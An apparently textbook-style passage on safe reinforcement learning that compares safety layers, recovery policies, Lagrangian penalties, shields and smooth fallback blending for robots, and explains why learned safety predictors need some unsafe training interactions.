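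This leaves no margin for error. If the true slope is 0.5, the corrected action produces a cost of 1.075, which exceeds the limit. Lowering the limit in the calculation to $C = 0.9$ adds a margin, giving an action of 0.5 and a true cost of 0.95. Dalal and colleagues used a similar margin, mainly because a moving object needs time to stop. In one of their simulations, a ball had to stay between 0 and 1, and the layer began correcting once the ball left the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

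The formula handles only one limit, so when there are several, such as the distances to several walls, the layer calculates $k$ for each and corrects only for the limit with the largest $k$. Dalal and colleagues saw no problems in corners, where two walls are close. A harder problem is that sometimes no possible action satisfies the limit. If the cost in the example has already reached 1.5, the formula gives an action of −1.25, which a motor with a range from −1 to 1 cannot produce. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, which extends the layer to several agents, proposes a way to handle such cases.

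To collect training data, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per task with purely random actions, ending each one at a time limit or as soon as the object crossed a boundary. They trained the slope network on this data before reinforcement learning began, and found that further training during reinforcement learning did not help. A single layer of ten hidden neurons was enough. When they instead held one random action for a whole episode, the network's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Low prediction error on recorded data is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work, and varied actions seem to matter more.

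They tested the layer on four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship between walls, and ran each ten times. With the safety layer, the agent never crossed a boundary during reinforcement learning. For comparison, they instead penalized the agent for coming close to a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and a significant share of episodes ended in a crossing with every width. On the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the safety layer learned to reach the target, because crossings no longer cut its episodes short.

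The count of zero covers only the second phase of training. Any crossings in the 1,000 random episodes came earlier and are among the unsafe interactions needed to train the predictor. Dalal and colleagues argue that in a real plant, a backup controller would take over at a conservative limit, so the recorded data would stay within the true operating limits. That is plausible for a cooling system, which already has such a controller, but a new robot may not have one.

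The results also depend on systems that respond quickly to actions. In the ball tasks, the action directly sets the ball's velocity. When the delivery robot slides at 20 centimetres per step, it needs 30 centimetres to stop, so a one-step layer would need at least that much slack, and more at higher speeds.

### Handing over to a recovery policy

A second policy can take over when the first proposes something dangerous. In Recovery RL, the method of Thananjeyan and colleagues, a *task policy* tries only to earn reward, and a recovery policy tries only to lower the critic's risk estimate. At each step the task policy proposes $a^{\text{task}}$, and the system executes

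$$a_t = \begin{cases} a^{\text{task}} & \text{if } \hat{Q}(s_t, a^{\text{task}}) \le \epsilon \\ a^{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $a^{\text{rec}}$ comes from the recovery policy. The separation means that neither policy has to trade reward against safety. It also means that the critic has two jobs, because it decides when to hand over and teaches the recovery policy what to do. If the critic wrongly gives some action a low risk, the recovery policy may learn to choose exactly that action. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that in most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when failures occurred. The critic had raised the alarm, but too late or without a good way out.

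A takeover also interferes with the task policy's learning. Suppose the robot is beside the ledge, five steps from the dock. Driving forward is worth $0.95^5$, about 0.77. The task policy's network has not been trained on a burst to the right here and estimates its value at 0.80, so the task policy proposes the burst. The critic blocks it, and the recovery policy moves the robot left, towards the middle of the platform. The obvious way to record this step is "left, moved to the middle, no reward". Training on that record improves the estimate for left but leaves the estimate for right at 0.80. The next time the robot reaches this spot, the task policy proposes the same burst and the recovery policy overrules it again.

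Thananjeyan and colleagues solve this by *relabelling* the action. The task policy's record becomes "right, moved to the middle, no reward", as if the robot had executed the proposal. If the trip through the middle adds four steps, the estimate for right falls towards $0.95^9$, or 0.63, and the task policy starts to propose driving forward instead. The critic and the recovery policy train on a separate record of the action the robot really took, so that the critic learns that moving left was safe. In a simulated task where an arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, the agent rarely succeeded without relabelling.

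In effect, the task policy learns in an altered world, where a burst to the right moves the robot left. Thananjeyan and colleagues describe it as a new environment with its own dynamics. The policy therefore learns that a burst to the right wastes time, but not that it leads over the edge. If someone later switches off the filter to save computing time, the only thing keeping the robot on the platform is the policy's learned tendency to avoid detours.

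A recovery policy can reuse stored actions instead of relying on a neural network. *Improving Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning using Unsupervised Action Planning* (Hsu, Huang and Ha, 2021) describes an agent that stores every action that has brought it from a dangerous state back to a safe one, and groups the records by similarity. When the agent is in danger again, it looks up the matching group. If the group contains the action it proposed, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it takes the action from the group that earned the most reward. A measured signal, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, triggers the lookup, so this part of the system needs no learned predictor. Because the method relies on earlier escapes, it offers little help the first time the agent meets a new kind of danger.

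### Putting a price on risk

The remaining rule leaves the proposed action alone and changes what the policy learns to prefer. The designers choose a limit $\epsilon$ on the average predicted risk and multiply any excess by a price $\lambda$, called a *Lagrange multiplier*:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ R(\pi) - \lambda\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\hat{Q}(s,a)\right] - \epsilon\right)$$

Training alternates between two steps. The agent improves its policy under the current penalty for risk, and then the program raises the penalty if the average risk is above the limit or lowers it if the risk is below. This avoids one of Geibel and Wysotzki's objections to a fixed negative reward, that the designers have to guess the right penalty in advance.

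Suppose the robot falls on a quarter of its crossings by the ledge and never on the detour, the limit is 0.1, and the critic's estimates equal these probabilities. The ledge route returns $0.75 \times 0.60 = 0.45$ and the detour returns 0.36. The detour becomes the better choice when $0.45 - 0.25\lambda < 0.36$, which requires $\lambda$ to be above about 0.36. If $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises by half of the excess risk at each update, it grows by 0.075 each time and passes 0.36 after five updates. With 20 crossings between updates, the robot crosses by the ledge 100 times before switching to the detour. It falls on about 25 of those crossings, even though the critic's estimates were accurate throughout.

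The multiplier does not settle there either. The detour's risk is below the limit, so the next update lowers the multiplier to 0.325 and the ledge route becomes the better choice again. Over time the robot uses the ledge for about 40% of its crossings, which gives an average risk of 0.1, exactly the limit. The multiplier controls this average but does not limit the risk of any single action. Hsu, Huang and Ha make the same criticism, that Lagrangian methods ensure safety only in the long run and can be dangerous during training. When they added their memory of escapes to one such method, failures during learning fell on five of six simulated tasks and stayed the same on the sixth.

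Errors in the critic add to the problem, because the multiplier is adjusted using the critic's estimates. Mhamed and Gu (2023), in *SCPO*, blame wrong predictions of unsafe behaviour for unstable learning of the multiplier. They remove the multiplier and instead multiply each reward by the estimated probability that the episode stays safe, so that an agent gains nothing from reward it can only earn unsafely. Simple multiplication can still leave a risky action too attractive. If one action earns 10 but is unsafe half the time, and a safe action earns 2, the adjusted rewards are 5 and 2. Mhamed and Gu therefore raise the probability to a power. With the third power, the risky action is worth only 1.25. The method depends on their assumption that rewards are never negative, because multiplying a negative reward by a small probability would make a dangerous action look better.

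Designers can also combine a penalty with a filter. When Srinivasan and colleagues move their agent to a new task, the filter rejects risky actions that the policy proposes, and a penalty weighted by the multiplier trains the policy to propose fewer of them.

### A filter that stops the work

A filter can prevent every failure by stopping the agent from completing its task. Nakamura and colleagues saw this with their robot arm and its open bag of sweets when they compared their own filter with a switching filter, which hands over to a safety policy whenever the estimated margin of the proposed action is too small. In 60 trials, the arm without a filter spilled the sweets 62% of the time and lifted the bag safely 38% of the time. With the switching filter, it never spilled the sweets, but it stalled in 62% of trials and again succeeded in 38%.

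A count of failures alone would make that filter look perfect. The problem shows when the number of completed tasks stays flat or falls as failures disappear, and takeovers continue without the agent making progress. The obvious response is to raise the threshold, but this can also make the agent less safe. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes an agent with one threshold for handing control from the exploring policy to the safety policy and another for handing it back. On a cart-pole task, setting both to 70 let the agent explore more than lower settings did, but the paper reports "catastrophic performance in terms of safety during exploration".

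Separate thresholds for switching to the recovery policy and switching back can be useful, though. If the robot switches to the recovery policy at a risk of 0.2 and switches back as soon as the risk drops to 0.19, it may spend the whole episode going back and forth at the same distance from the ledge. Switching back only at 0.05 gives the recovery policy time to move the robot well clear, but the robot then spends longer under a policy that isn't trained to reach the dock.

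### Abrupt takeovers

Even a filter that judges every action correctly can disrupt learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* with a baseline called Simplex, which switches completely to a fallback controller when the system nears the boundary of a safe region. They calculated the region and the controller from a model of the system, so errors in a learned safety predictor could not explain the results.

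In their experiment, the fallback controller held a cart with an upright pole at position 0, while the learning policy had to bring it to 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. The further the target was from 0, the more the two controllers conflicted. With targets of 0.1 and 0.2 metres, the fallback controller took over less often at first, but the takeover rate levelled off after about 20,000 steps. At the same time, the error of the network that estimates expected returns rose sharply, and the policy stopped improving. In a training log, the signs of this conflict are a takeover rate that no longer falls and a return estimate that becomes less accurate with more data.

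Cao and colleagues give several reasons. Many algorithms improve a policy by calculating how a small change in its action would change the estimated return. During a takeover, the executed action doesn't depend on the policy's proposal, so a small change to the proposal has no effect and the policy learns nothing about how to avoid the next takeover. Treating the filter as part of the environment, as relabelling does, avoids this problem, but a weak, a medium and a strong burst to the right then all lead to the same recovery action and the same outcome, so the network cannot learn that the weak one was nearly acceptable. Because the switch is sudden, two almost identical states near the boundary can also have very different futures, which a network has difficulty fitting.

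Their alternative, AutoSafe, mixes the two actions instead of switching between them:

$$\tilde{a} = (1 - w)\,a^{\text{task}} + w\,a^{\text{safe}}, \qquad w = \frac{e^{p(1-\Delta)} - 1}{e^{p} - 1}$$

$\Delta$ is the safety margin, scaled so that 1 is clearly safe and 0 is the boundary, and the system learns the sharpness $p$ along with the policy. At $\Delta = 0.5$, the fallback action has a weight of about 0.18 when $p$ is 3 and 0.05 when $p$ is 6, so a larger $p$ delays the intervention. At the boundary the weight is 1 and the fallback controller has full control. Mixing also reduces random exploration near danger, since a weight of 0.5 halves the random variation in the executed action.

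Cao and colleagues compared several methods on simulated tasks. The averages over five runs for three of these tasks were:

| Method | Cart-pole: return | Cart-pole: violations | Quadrotor: return | Quadrotor: violations | Quadruped: return | Quadruped: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | 478.6 | 74.4 | 0.6 | 2,437 | 601.5 | 1,896 |
| Abrupt takeover (Simplex) | 384.5 | 0 | 17.5 | 50 | 1,880.5 | 0.2 |
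| Projection | 448.2 | 43.8 | 132.4 | 877 | 12.9 | 17,502 |
| Lagrange multiplier | 474.9 | 99.2 | 0.0 | 262,756 | 17.9 | 17,825 |
| Gradual mixing (AutoSafe) | 477.7 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 | 2,015.2 | 0 |

The comparison between abrupt takeover and gradual mixing is the most informative, because both used the same kind of safe region and fallback controller. The difference is very large on the quadrotor. On the quadruped, returns varied by several hundred between runs, so the gap of 135 may be due to chance. The Lagrangian agent's poor results are weaker evidence about the rule itself, because that agent had to learn about safety from its own violations, while the takeover and mixing agents started with a certified controller. The work is also less useful to designers of neural predictors who cannot model the robot's dynamics, because they would have no such controller to mix in.

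### Task actions that the critic has rarely seen

Training on the safety policy alone leaves a critic with few examples of the working policy's actions, the problem that Nakamura and colleagues met with their robot arm. It matters more in their own filter, which replaces switching with a form of projection. Their critic estimates the worst future margin after an action, and the filter picks the action closest to the proposal that satisfies

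$$Q(s,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\left(Q(s, a^{\text{safe}}) - \epsilon\right)$$

Here $a^{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's action, so the right-hand side depends on the best margin still available. The term $\epsilon$ allows for learning errors, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the margin an action may use up. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, a robot that could keep a margin of 45 centimetres may choose an action that leaves as little as 39. If it could keep only 15 centimetres, it has to leave at least 13.5. The robot can approach the ledge, but in smaller and smaller steps. The filter checks about 7,600 candidate actions in 10 milliseconds and falls back on the safety policy if none is acceptable.

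This rule places greater demands on the critic than switching does, because it compares thousands of actions that differ only slightly from the working policy's proposal. To test how much the missing examples matter, Nakamura and colleagues had the arm attempt a fixed, unsafe lifting motion that always spilled the sweets without a filter. When the critic had trained without task data, the filtered arm moved erratically and spilled the sweets in 20% of trials. When the critic had trained on an equal mix of task and safety data, the arm slid the bag along the table instead of tipping it. The researchers show only ten movements per method, so the 20% is a rough figure.

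Erratic corrections are a warning that the critic may be unreliable, because an unreliable critic will give neighbouring actions very different values. Searching thousands of candidates makes these errors more dangerous, since the filter can pick an action that passes only because the critic overestimated its margin. Checking more candidates therefore helps the filter find a safe action when the critic is accurate, but makes it more likely to pick a misjudged one when the critic is inaccurate.

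### Wrong estimates and missing labels

Anderson and colleagues listed approximation error as a separate weakness of neural predictors. How much this error matters depends partly on the rule that uses the prediction to block or replace an action.

| Rule | Risk estimated too low | Risk estimated too high | Failure label for the rejected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | The agent executes a dangerous action | The agent picks another action, or the least risky one if none passes | None |
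| Projection | The corrected action breaks the limit | The correction is larger than necessary | None, but a linear model can infer it from the corrected action |
| Takeover | The task policy keeps control | The recovery policy interrupts safe work, and the agent may stall | None |
| Lagrange multiplier | The policy moves towards dangerous actions | The policy avoids useful actions | The rule rejects nothing, so every executed action gets a label |

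With any of the three filters, the critic can correct an underestimate of risk after the robot acts on it and fails. If the robot executes the burst to the right and falls, the critic gets a label that contradicts its estimate. But if the critic overestimates the risk of driving forward at 0.5, the filter blocks that action every time, so the critic never gets a label showing that it is safe. Relabelling does not help, since it gives the task policy a reward and a next state for the blocked action but gives the critic no failure signal.

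Projection is a partial exception. In the earlier example, the system executes an action of 0.75 and measures the cost. If the cost is 0.9 instead of 1, the slope must be about 0.27, and the blocked action of 1 would have had a cost of about 0.97, within the limit. The system has learned that the blocked action was safe without trying it. This works because the cost is continuous and the model is linear in the action. With a label of only 0 or 1, the system could infer almost nothing about the outcome at 1 from the safe outcome at 0.75.

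The multiplier avoids the problem of missing labels because it doesn't block or replace the actions the policy proposes. The policy may learn to avoid an action whose risk the critic overestimates, but random exploration still produces that action occasionally, and each attempt gives the critic a new label. Some of those labels come from falls that a filter would have prevented.

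## Why training the predictor requires unsafe interactions

When a safety predictor rates a dangerous action too low, the usual correction is a fall. Designers might hope to avoid the falls by making the robot careful from its first step. The argument that care is not enough has four premises:

- The predictor learns what is dangerous only from labels.
- The label is 1 if a step ends in failure and 0 otherwise.
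- The learner starts with no knowledge of where failures lie.
- All the training data come from the agent's own steps in the real environment.

Suppose that two platforms look identical to the robot's sensors, but one has a drop along its right side and the other has a low rail there that would stop the robot. Until the robot tries a burst to the right at the edge, both platforms produce the same records, so training produces the same predictor. If that predictor allows the burst, the robot falls on the platform with the drop. If it blocks the burst, the robot never learns that the burst is harmless on the platform with the rail. No training method can get both platforms right unless the robot tries the burst, and the robot falls when it does so on the platform with the drop.

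*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* also concludes that an agent has to fail occasionally if it trains only on its own steps and gets only a 0-or-1 failure signal. The paper calls zero failures "impossible" under these conditions.

The premises rule out an accurate predictor of a danger that nobody has met, but a robot can still be safe without one. A robot that stays in the middle of the platform never falls, and its predictor outputs 0 everywhere. That predictor is wrong about the ledge, but the error does no harm as long as the robot stays away from it. The premises also establish a need for only one fall per hidden danger, so Anderson and colleagues' word "numerous" needs a separate argument.

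### Assumptions that break the argument

Each premise fails if the designers can make a suitable assumption.

If safety changes smoothly from place to place, the predictor does not depend on labels alone, because a measurement in one spot also limits how safe or dangerous a spot a few centimetres away can be. If the safety signal is graded, such as a distance to the edge, the robot can learn from safe steps where the danger is. If the designers know a set of safe actions or a safe controller, the robot can start with those. If labels come from a person watching or from another robot's records, this robot does not have to produce the failures itself.

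Any one of these assumptions is often too weak by itself to prevent failures. A graded reading does not help if it can change suddenly, since a robot could measure a grip of 0.8 right up to the edge of a puddle of oil. Smoothness does not help if the only signal is whether the robot has failed, because that signal jumps from 0 to 1. A safe starting point does not show where the robot can go next. The method described earlier, which extends a safe region by measuring grip, avoids failures because it combines a safe start, a graded reading and a limit on how sharply safety can change.

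*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* objects that most earlier methods relied on something of this kind, such as a function that reports whether a state is safe, a default safe controller, or full knowledge of the unsafe states. It places Dalal and colleagues' safety layer in a separate group of methods that become safe only after training. This fits the 1,000 random episodes that preceded reinforcement learning, though it seems harsh given that the layer prevented every boundary crossing during reinforcement learning itself.

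### A safe start that leads nowhere

Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, worked out when a safe start is enough. In their setting, a learner picks an action in each round, suffers a loss, and gets a noisy measurement of a constraint function $f^*$ for that action. An action is safe if $f^*$ is at most 0. The learner doesn't know $f^*$, but it knows a family of functions that contains it. It keeps every function that fits the measurements so far and derives two sets from them:

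- The *pessimistic set* contains the actions that are safe under every remaining function.
- The *optimistic set* contains the actions that are safe under at least one of them.

A learner that must never break the constraint can take actions only from the pessimistic set. Each informative measurement rules out some functions, which can add actions to that set. Sridharan and Yoo point out that the learner needs a non-empty safe set at the start, or it cannot safely take its first action.

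The process can stall immediately. Suppose an action is a list of motor commands $a$, the constraint is $f \cdot a \le 0$ for an unknown list of numbers $f$, and the only action known to be safe is $a = 0$, with the motors off. If the robot leaves the motors off and measures the constraint, the true value is $f \cdot 0 = 0$ whatever $f$ is. The measurement therefore rules out no values of $f$, and the pessimistic set stays the same however many times the robot repeats the measurement.

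Sridharan and Yoo prove a general version for a learner that starts with a set of safe actions and never breaks the constraint. Over $T$ rounds, the learner loses at least $cT$ compared with the best safe action if two conditions hold. First, even if the learner knew the constraint exactly on that set, every action outside the set would be unsafe under at least one constraint function that was still possible. Second, the best action in the set is worse than the best safe action overall by at least $c$. The delivery robot would face this loss if a rail made the ledge route completely safe but nothing the robot could measure on the detour revealed it. The ledge route would return 0.60 and the detour returns 0.36, so the robot would lose 0.24 per trip, or 240 over 1,000 trips, however much it practiced on the detour.

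The result is better if the constraint is linear in the action and all actions up to some size $b$ are safe at the start. The learner can then scale down any action until it fits into the pessimistic set, and the smaller action still provides some information about the slope. With $d$ numbers in each action, the total loss over $T$ rounds grows at most roughly as $(d/b)\sqrt{T}$. With high probability, the average loss per round therefore shrinks towards zero without a single violation.

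Even a 0-or-1 signal can be informative in this framework if the probability that it is 1 depends on the constraint value, as with a warning light that flickers more often near the ledge. A fall sensor is not informative in this sense because it stays at 0 for every safe action.

The theorems cover single decisions, with no state carried over from one to the next, and Sridharan and Yoo leave reinforcement learning to future work. Their stalling example still applies, though, because a robot with its motors off has nothing more to measure even when the problem includes states and delayed consequences.

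### What "safe in every episode" allows

In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2025) require the learner to know a policy that stays strictly below the cost limit, and that policy's costs. They cite Bernasconi and colleagues (2022), who showed that, without further assumptions, a learner cannot both stay within the constraints throughout and approach the best safe performance, even in a problem with a handful of actions and no states. They argue that real applications usually have a policy that stays strictly below the limit, because doing nothing violates no constraint. Doing nothing is safe for a delivery robot that can stay parked, but not for an aircraft in flight or a robot balancing on two legs.

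Their algorithm randomises between the known policy and a more ambitious one in each episode. As a simplified example, suppose the limit on the expected cost is 0.01, which for a fall signal means a 1% chance of a fall per episode, and the known policy is to stay parked, at a cost of 0. If the robot knows nothing about a new route, it has to assume that it could fall every time. It can still try the route with probability 0.01, since $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$. If the known policy already has a cost of 0.005, the largest allowed probability $p$ satisfies $p + (1-p) \times 0.005 = 0.01$, which gives about one episode in 200. The less slack the known policy leaves below the limit, the slower the exploration, and Stradi and colleagues prove that some dependence on this slack is unavoidable.

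The robot can therefore fall even if the algorithm satisfies its constraint in every episode, because the constraint only limits the probability, before each episode starts, that the robot will fall. A 1% limit allows an average of 100 falls over 10,000 episodes. The algorithm can collect these falls as training data without violating the guarantee.

If a strictly safe policy exists but nobody knows it, the learner in Stradi and colleagues' method can still keep the total violation below a constant that doesn't grow with the number of episodes. It uses a fixed number of episodes to find such a policy, which requires a one-off period of unsafe exploration, and then continues as before. These results apply to finite tables of states and actions.

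### Why one failure is not enough

A neural predictor has to recognise danger in many situations, including ones it has not met exactly. Suppose its designers decide that it needs 100 recorded falls. If each episode ends in a fall with probability $p$, collecting $k$ falls takes $k/p$ episodes on average. With 20 steps per episode, the cost is:

| Chance of a fall per episode | Falls collected | Episodes needed | Steps taken |
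|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 |

The number of falls is the same in every row, but the number of potentially unsafe interactions rises a hundredfold. A careful robot does less damage per day but takes far longer to gather its training data. Anderson and colleagues' objection therefore applies most strongly where failures are rare. Failures also become rarer during training, because a predictor that starts to work prevents some of the failures it still needs to learn from.

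The figure of 100 may be far too low. The delivery robot's state has four dimensions, two for position and two for velocity. Dividing each into ten bins gives $10^4 = 10{,}000$ cells. The boundary between safe and unsafe states has one dimension fewer. If it crosses the grid once for each combination of three of the variables, it passes through about $10^3 = 1{,}000$ cells. A learner that treats every cell separately and must fall once in each of these needs 1,000 falls, which take at least 100,000 episodes at a failure rate of 1%. It would take longer in practice, because some cells come up much less often than others. With twelve state variables, still few for a walking robot, the boundary would pass through about $10^{11}$ cells.

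Neural networks exist partly to avoid having to sample every cell of such a grid. If the boundary follows a simple rule about stopping distance, a few dozen falls at different speeds might be enough to fit it. The grid count assumes no generalisation, so it is a poor forecast for a network. It does show how much a network must generalise to learn from fewer examples, and the designers usually can't tell beforehand whether theirs will.

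#### Danger several steps away

A failure also has to teach the predictor about the steps that led to it. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, find the supercritical states, those from which no policy can guarantee avoiding failure, by working backwards from the failures:

$$U_h = U_{h+1} \cup \{\, s : \text{every action in } s \text{ can lead into } U_{h+1} \,\}$$

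Here $U_h$ is the set of states to avoid at step $h$, and at the last step it contains only the failures themselves.

A learner that treats unfamiliar actions as safe until it has evidence against them must see every action from a state fail before it can conclude that the state is hopeless. Suppose a robot is already sliding and will fall whatever it does. One step before the fall, the learner has to try all four bursts, which means four falls. If each burst two steps before the fall leads to a different state, the learner needs $4 \times 4 = 16$ falls, and three steps before, it needs 64. The true number is smaller because many of these paths lead through the same states in practice, but a hopeless state generally takes more failures to identify the further it is from the fall.

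A safety critic partly avoids this problem because it predicts what will happen under the current policy rather than under the best possible one. One crash can raise its risk estimate for the whole path. But its estimates depend on the policy that produced the data, which has the drawbacks described earlier.

#### A policy that keeps changing

As training goes on, the agent reaches new states that its earlier failures may not cover. Suppose the robot learned to brake when it was moving at 20 centimetres per step and needed 30 centimetres to stop. To earn its reward sooner, it speeds up to 30 centimetres per step, and its stopping distance becomes $25 + 20 + 15 + 10 + 5 = 75$ centimetres. If the predictor's records all come from the slower robot, they contain only safe outcomes from 50 centimetres away. At the new speed, the robot will slide over the ledge from that distance even if it brakes,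 and it may take several falls before the predictions become accurate again.

Reward is therefore part of the reason the predictor needs new failures to train on. Freezing the policy would stop the boundary from moving, but it would also stop the learning that the predictor was meant to make safe.

#### The first estimates

Before training, a network's risk estimates depend on its random starting weights and may be too low or too high. If they are too low, the robot has to fail to correct them. Xiong and colleagues deliberately start their algorithm with low estimates, treating states as safe until there is evidence that they are not. They accept that an algorithm with no prior knowledge of the environment cannot achieve zero violations. High starting estimates avoid these failures but cause a different problem.

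### Blocked actions produce no labels

An overestimate can last indefinitely if a filter acts on it. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for shields, which are filters that use a model of the environment. The agent knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. It estimates the probabilities from its own steps and puts an interval around each estimate. The intervals narrow as it collects more data.

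In their example, an action leads to an unsafe state with a probability between 10% and 30%, and the application allows at most 20%. A *robust* shield uses the worst case, 30%, and blocks the action. The agent then never takes it, so the interval never narrows, even if the true probability is 12%. An *optimistic* shield uses 10% and allows the action. The agent can then collect data, but if the true probability is 28%, it does so at a risk above the 20% limit. Brorholt and colleagues warn that an overly conservative shield can prevent exploration altogether, and the agent then can't collect the data needed to refine the shield.

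Bad luck can also make a filter permanently block an acceptable action. Suppose an action on the platform ends in a fall 10% of the time, and the filter blocks anything with an estimated risk above 20%. The filter should allow this action. But if it estimates the risk from the first two attempts and never reverses a block, one fall is enough to exclude the action, because it gives an estimate of 50%. The chance of at least one fall in two attempts is $1 - 0.9^2 = 19\%$, so the filter permanently blocks about a fifth of such actions. If the filter waits for ten attempts, it blocks the action only after three or more falls, which happens about 7% of the time.

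Waiting longer before ruling out an action causes more failures if the action really is dangerous. If its true risk is 50%, two attempts cause one fall on average and ten cause five. Without other information, the designers can wrongly rule out fewer good actions only by accepting more failures.

A neural predictor reduces this problem because its estimate for a blocked action can change when labels arrive for similar actions. If the robot drives past the same spot a little further from the ledge without falling, the network may lower its estimate of the danger at the ledge too. The lower estimate may be correct or dangerously wrong, and the network has no label at the ledge to distinguish the two cases, as with the two platforms that look the same.

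### Results that limit the exposure

Sridharan and Yoo show that a learner cannot always avoid every violation and still do well, but they do not establish how many violations it needs. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected number needed before the learner can stop committing them is finite. They agree that unsafe events during training are "unavoidable" for a learner like theirs, which starts with no safe set and receives only a 0-or-1 damage signal.

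Their simplest case is a row of slot machines, some of which cause damage with positive probability. The learner tries machines at random and permanently discards each one the first time it causes damage. A harmless machine never causes damage, so the learner never discards it by mistake. A machine that causes damage with probability $\mu_a$ takes $1/\mu_a$ attempts on average to give itself away. The *exposure*, the number of times the learner uses an unsafe machine whether or not damage follows, therefore satisfies

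$$\mathbb{E}[\text{exposure}] \le \sum_{a \text{ unsafe}} \frac{1}{\mu_a}$$

For three unsafe machines with damage probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01, the expected exposure is at most $2 + 10 + 100 = 112$ attempts. Three of those attempts cause damage, one for each machine, and the other 109 risk damage without causing it. The machine that fails least often accounts for 100 of the 112 attempts, just as rare falls dominated the total for the delivery robot.

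For problems with states, the learner keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action. Every entry starts at 0, meaning presumed safe. It changes permanently to $-\infty$ if the pair causes damage, or if the pair leads to a state whose actions are all marked. Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples $T$ until the table is correct:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] \le (L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1)$$

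$|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. $L$ is the longest delay, in steps, before an unsafe choice can be detected, and $\rho$ is a lower limit on the probability of any possible transition. For a platform of 36 squares with four actions, $L = 3$ and $\rho = 0.05$, the bound is about 57,000 samples. The exposure can't exceed this number either. The number of damaging events is much lower, at most 144, because the learner marks any of the 144 state-action pairs that causes damage and never samples it again.

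Castellano and colleagues argue that finding the safe actions is fundamentally easier than finding the best ones. The standard bound they cite for a near-optimal policy has a factor of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon^2)$, where $\epsilon$ is the allowed shortfall in return. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this factor is 800,000, while the factor for safety in the example, $(L+1)/\rho$, is 80. Both numbers come from bounds with constants left out, so their ratio only shows how the two problems scale. The advantage would disappear if some dangerous transition happened only once in a million attempts, because $(L+1)/\rho$ would then be 4 million.

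This result weakens the case against learned safety, since it needs neither a graded signal nor prior knowledge. But it relies on conditions that the delivery robot doesn't meet. The proof assumes the learner can sample any pair of state and action at will, as if someone could place the robot at any spot, at any speed, and restart it after each fall. In the paper's simulation, the agent instead moves through whole episodes from random starting points, steering through a square room with an obstacle. The room is a grid of 21 by 21 positions, which with 8 headings and 8 steering commands makes 28,224 pairs. The reported table was learned over two million episodes.

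#### Zero tolerance is cheaper to learn

Castellano and colleagues' learner is designed to allow no risk, so it discards an action after one damaging event. This makes the labels very informative, but it can rule out too many actions. If a wheel can slip anywhere near the ledge, every action there has some chance of causing a fall, and the learner discards them all. If slips can happen everywhere, it may have no actions left.

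Most neural predictors work with a risk threshold, so one fall isn't enough to tell whether an action is acceptable. For slot machines, Castellano and colleagues use a statistical test that compares how well the record of damage fits a rate at the limit $\mu$ and a slightly lower rate, $\mu - \varepsilon$. The learner discards the machine once the evidence for the higher rate is strong enough. With a limit of 10%, a lower rate of 5% and at most a 5% chance of discarding a machine at or below the lower rate, their bound is about 146 attempts for each unsafe machine. A machine just over the limit would cause damage in about 15 of them. Tolerating some risk therefore leads to more damage during training, because the learner has to measure a frequency instead of waiting for a single event.

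A related paper, *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), instead gives the agent a budget of damaging events per run. The agent has to track how much of the budget it has used. In one example, the best policy collects reward along with damage until the budget is gone, then switches to the harmless option. Such a budget may be reasonable for scuffs and light bumps, but it has to be zero for a robot that its first fall would destroy.

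#### When violations keep accumulating

Xiong and colleagues reach a less favourable bound in a setting with noisy, graded costs. Each state has a cost between 0 and 1, and the learner adds up the amount by which every visited state exceeds a limit $\tau$. Safe steps cannot cancel out unsafe ones. After $T$ steps in an environment with $S$ states, the total violation of their algorithm grows at most as

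$$\sqrt{ST} + S^2AH^2$$

up to constants and logarithms, where $A$ is the number of actions and $H$ the length of an episode. They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm whose losses in reward stay small must suffer a violation of order $\sqrt{ST}$. Four times as many steps then bring twice the total violation. The rate per step keeps falling, but the total never stops growing.

This is compatible with a finite exposure if every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some gap $C_{\text{gap}}$. The $\sqrt{ST}$ term then becomes $S/C_{\text{gap}}$, and the total stays below a constant however long the agent runs. The worst case for Xiong and colleagues includes states whose cost is barely above the limit, so the learner has to revisit them many times to distinguish a small excess from noise. The bound with a gap fits the ledge better because the cost of a fall is very clear,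 while the worst-case bound fits dangers that are a matter of degree, such as a motor that runs slightly too hot.

The constant can still be very large. For 36 states, four actions and episodes of 20 steps, $S^2AH^2$ is about 2.1 million. It comes from counting the times an action leads to a state that the learner has never seen follow it. This can happen at most $S^2AH$ times, and each time can lead to violations for the rest of the episode. Since a single step adds at most 1 to the violation, the bound rules out nothing until the robot has taken more than two million steps. The real number of violations would almost certainly be far lower, but the theorem doesn't show how much lower.

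### Not every failure is worth having

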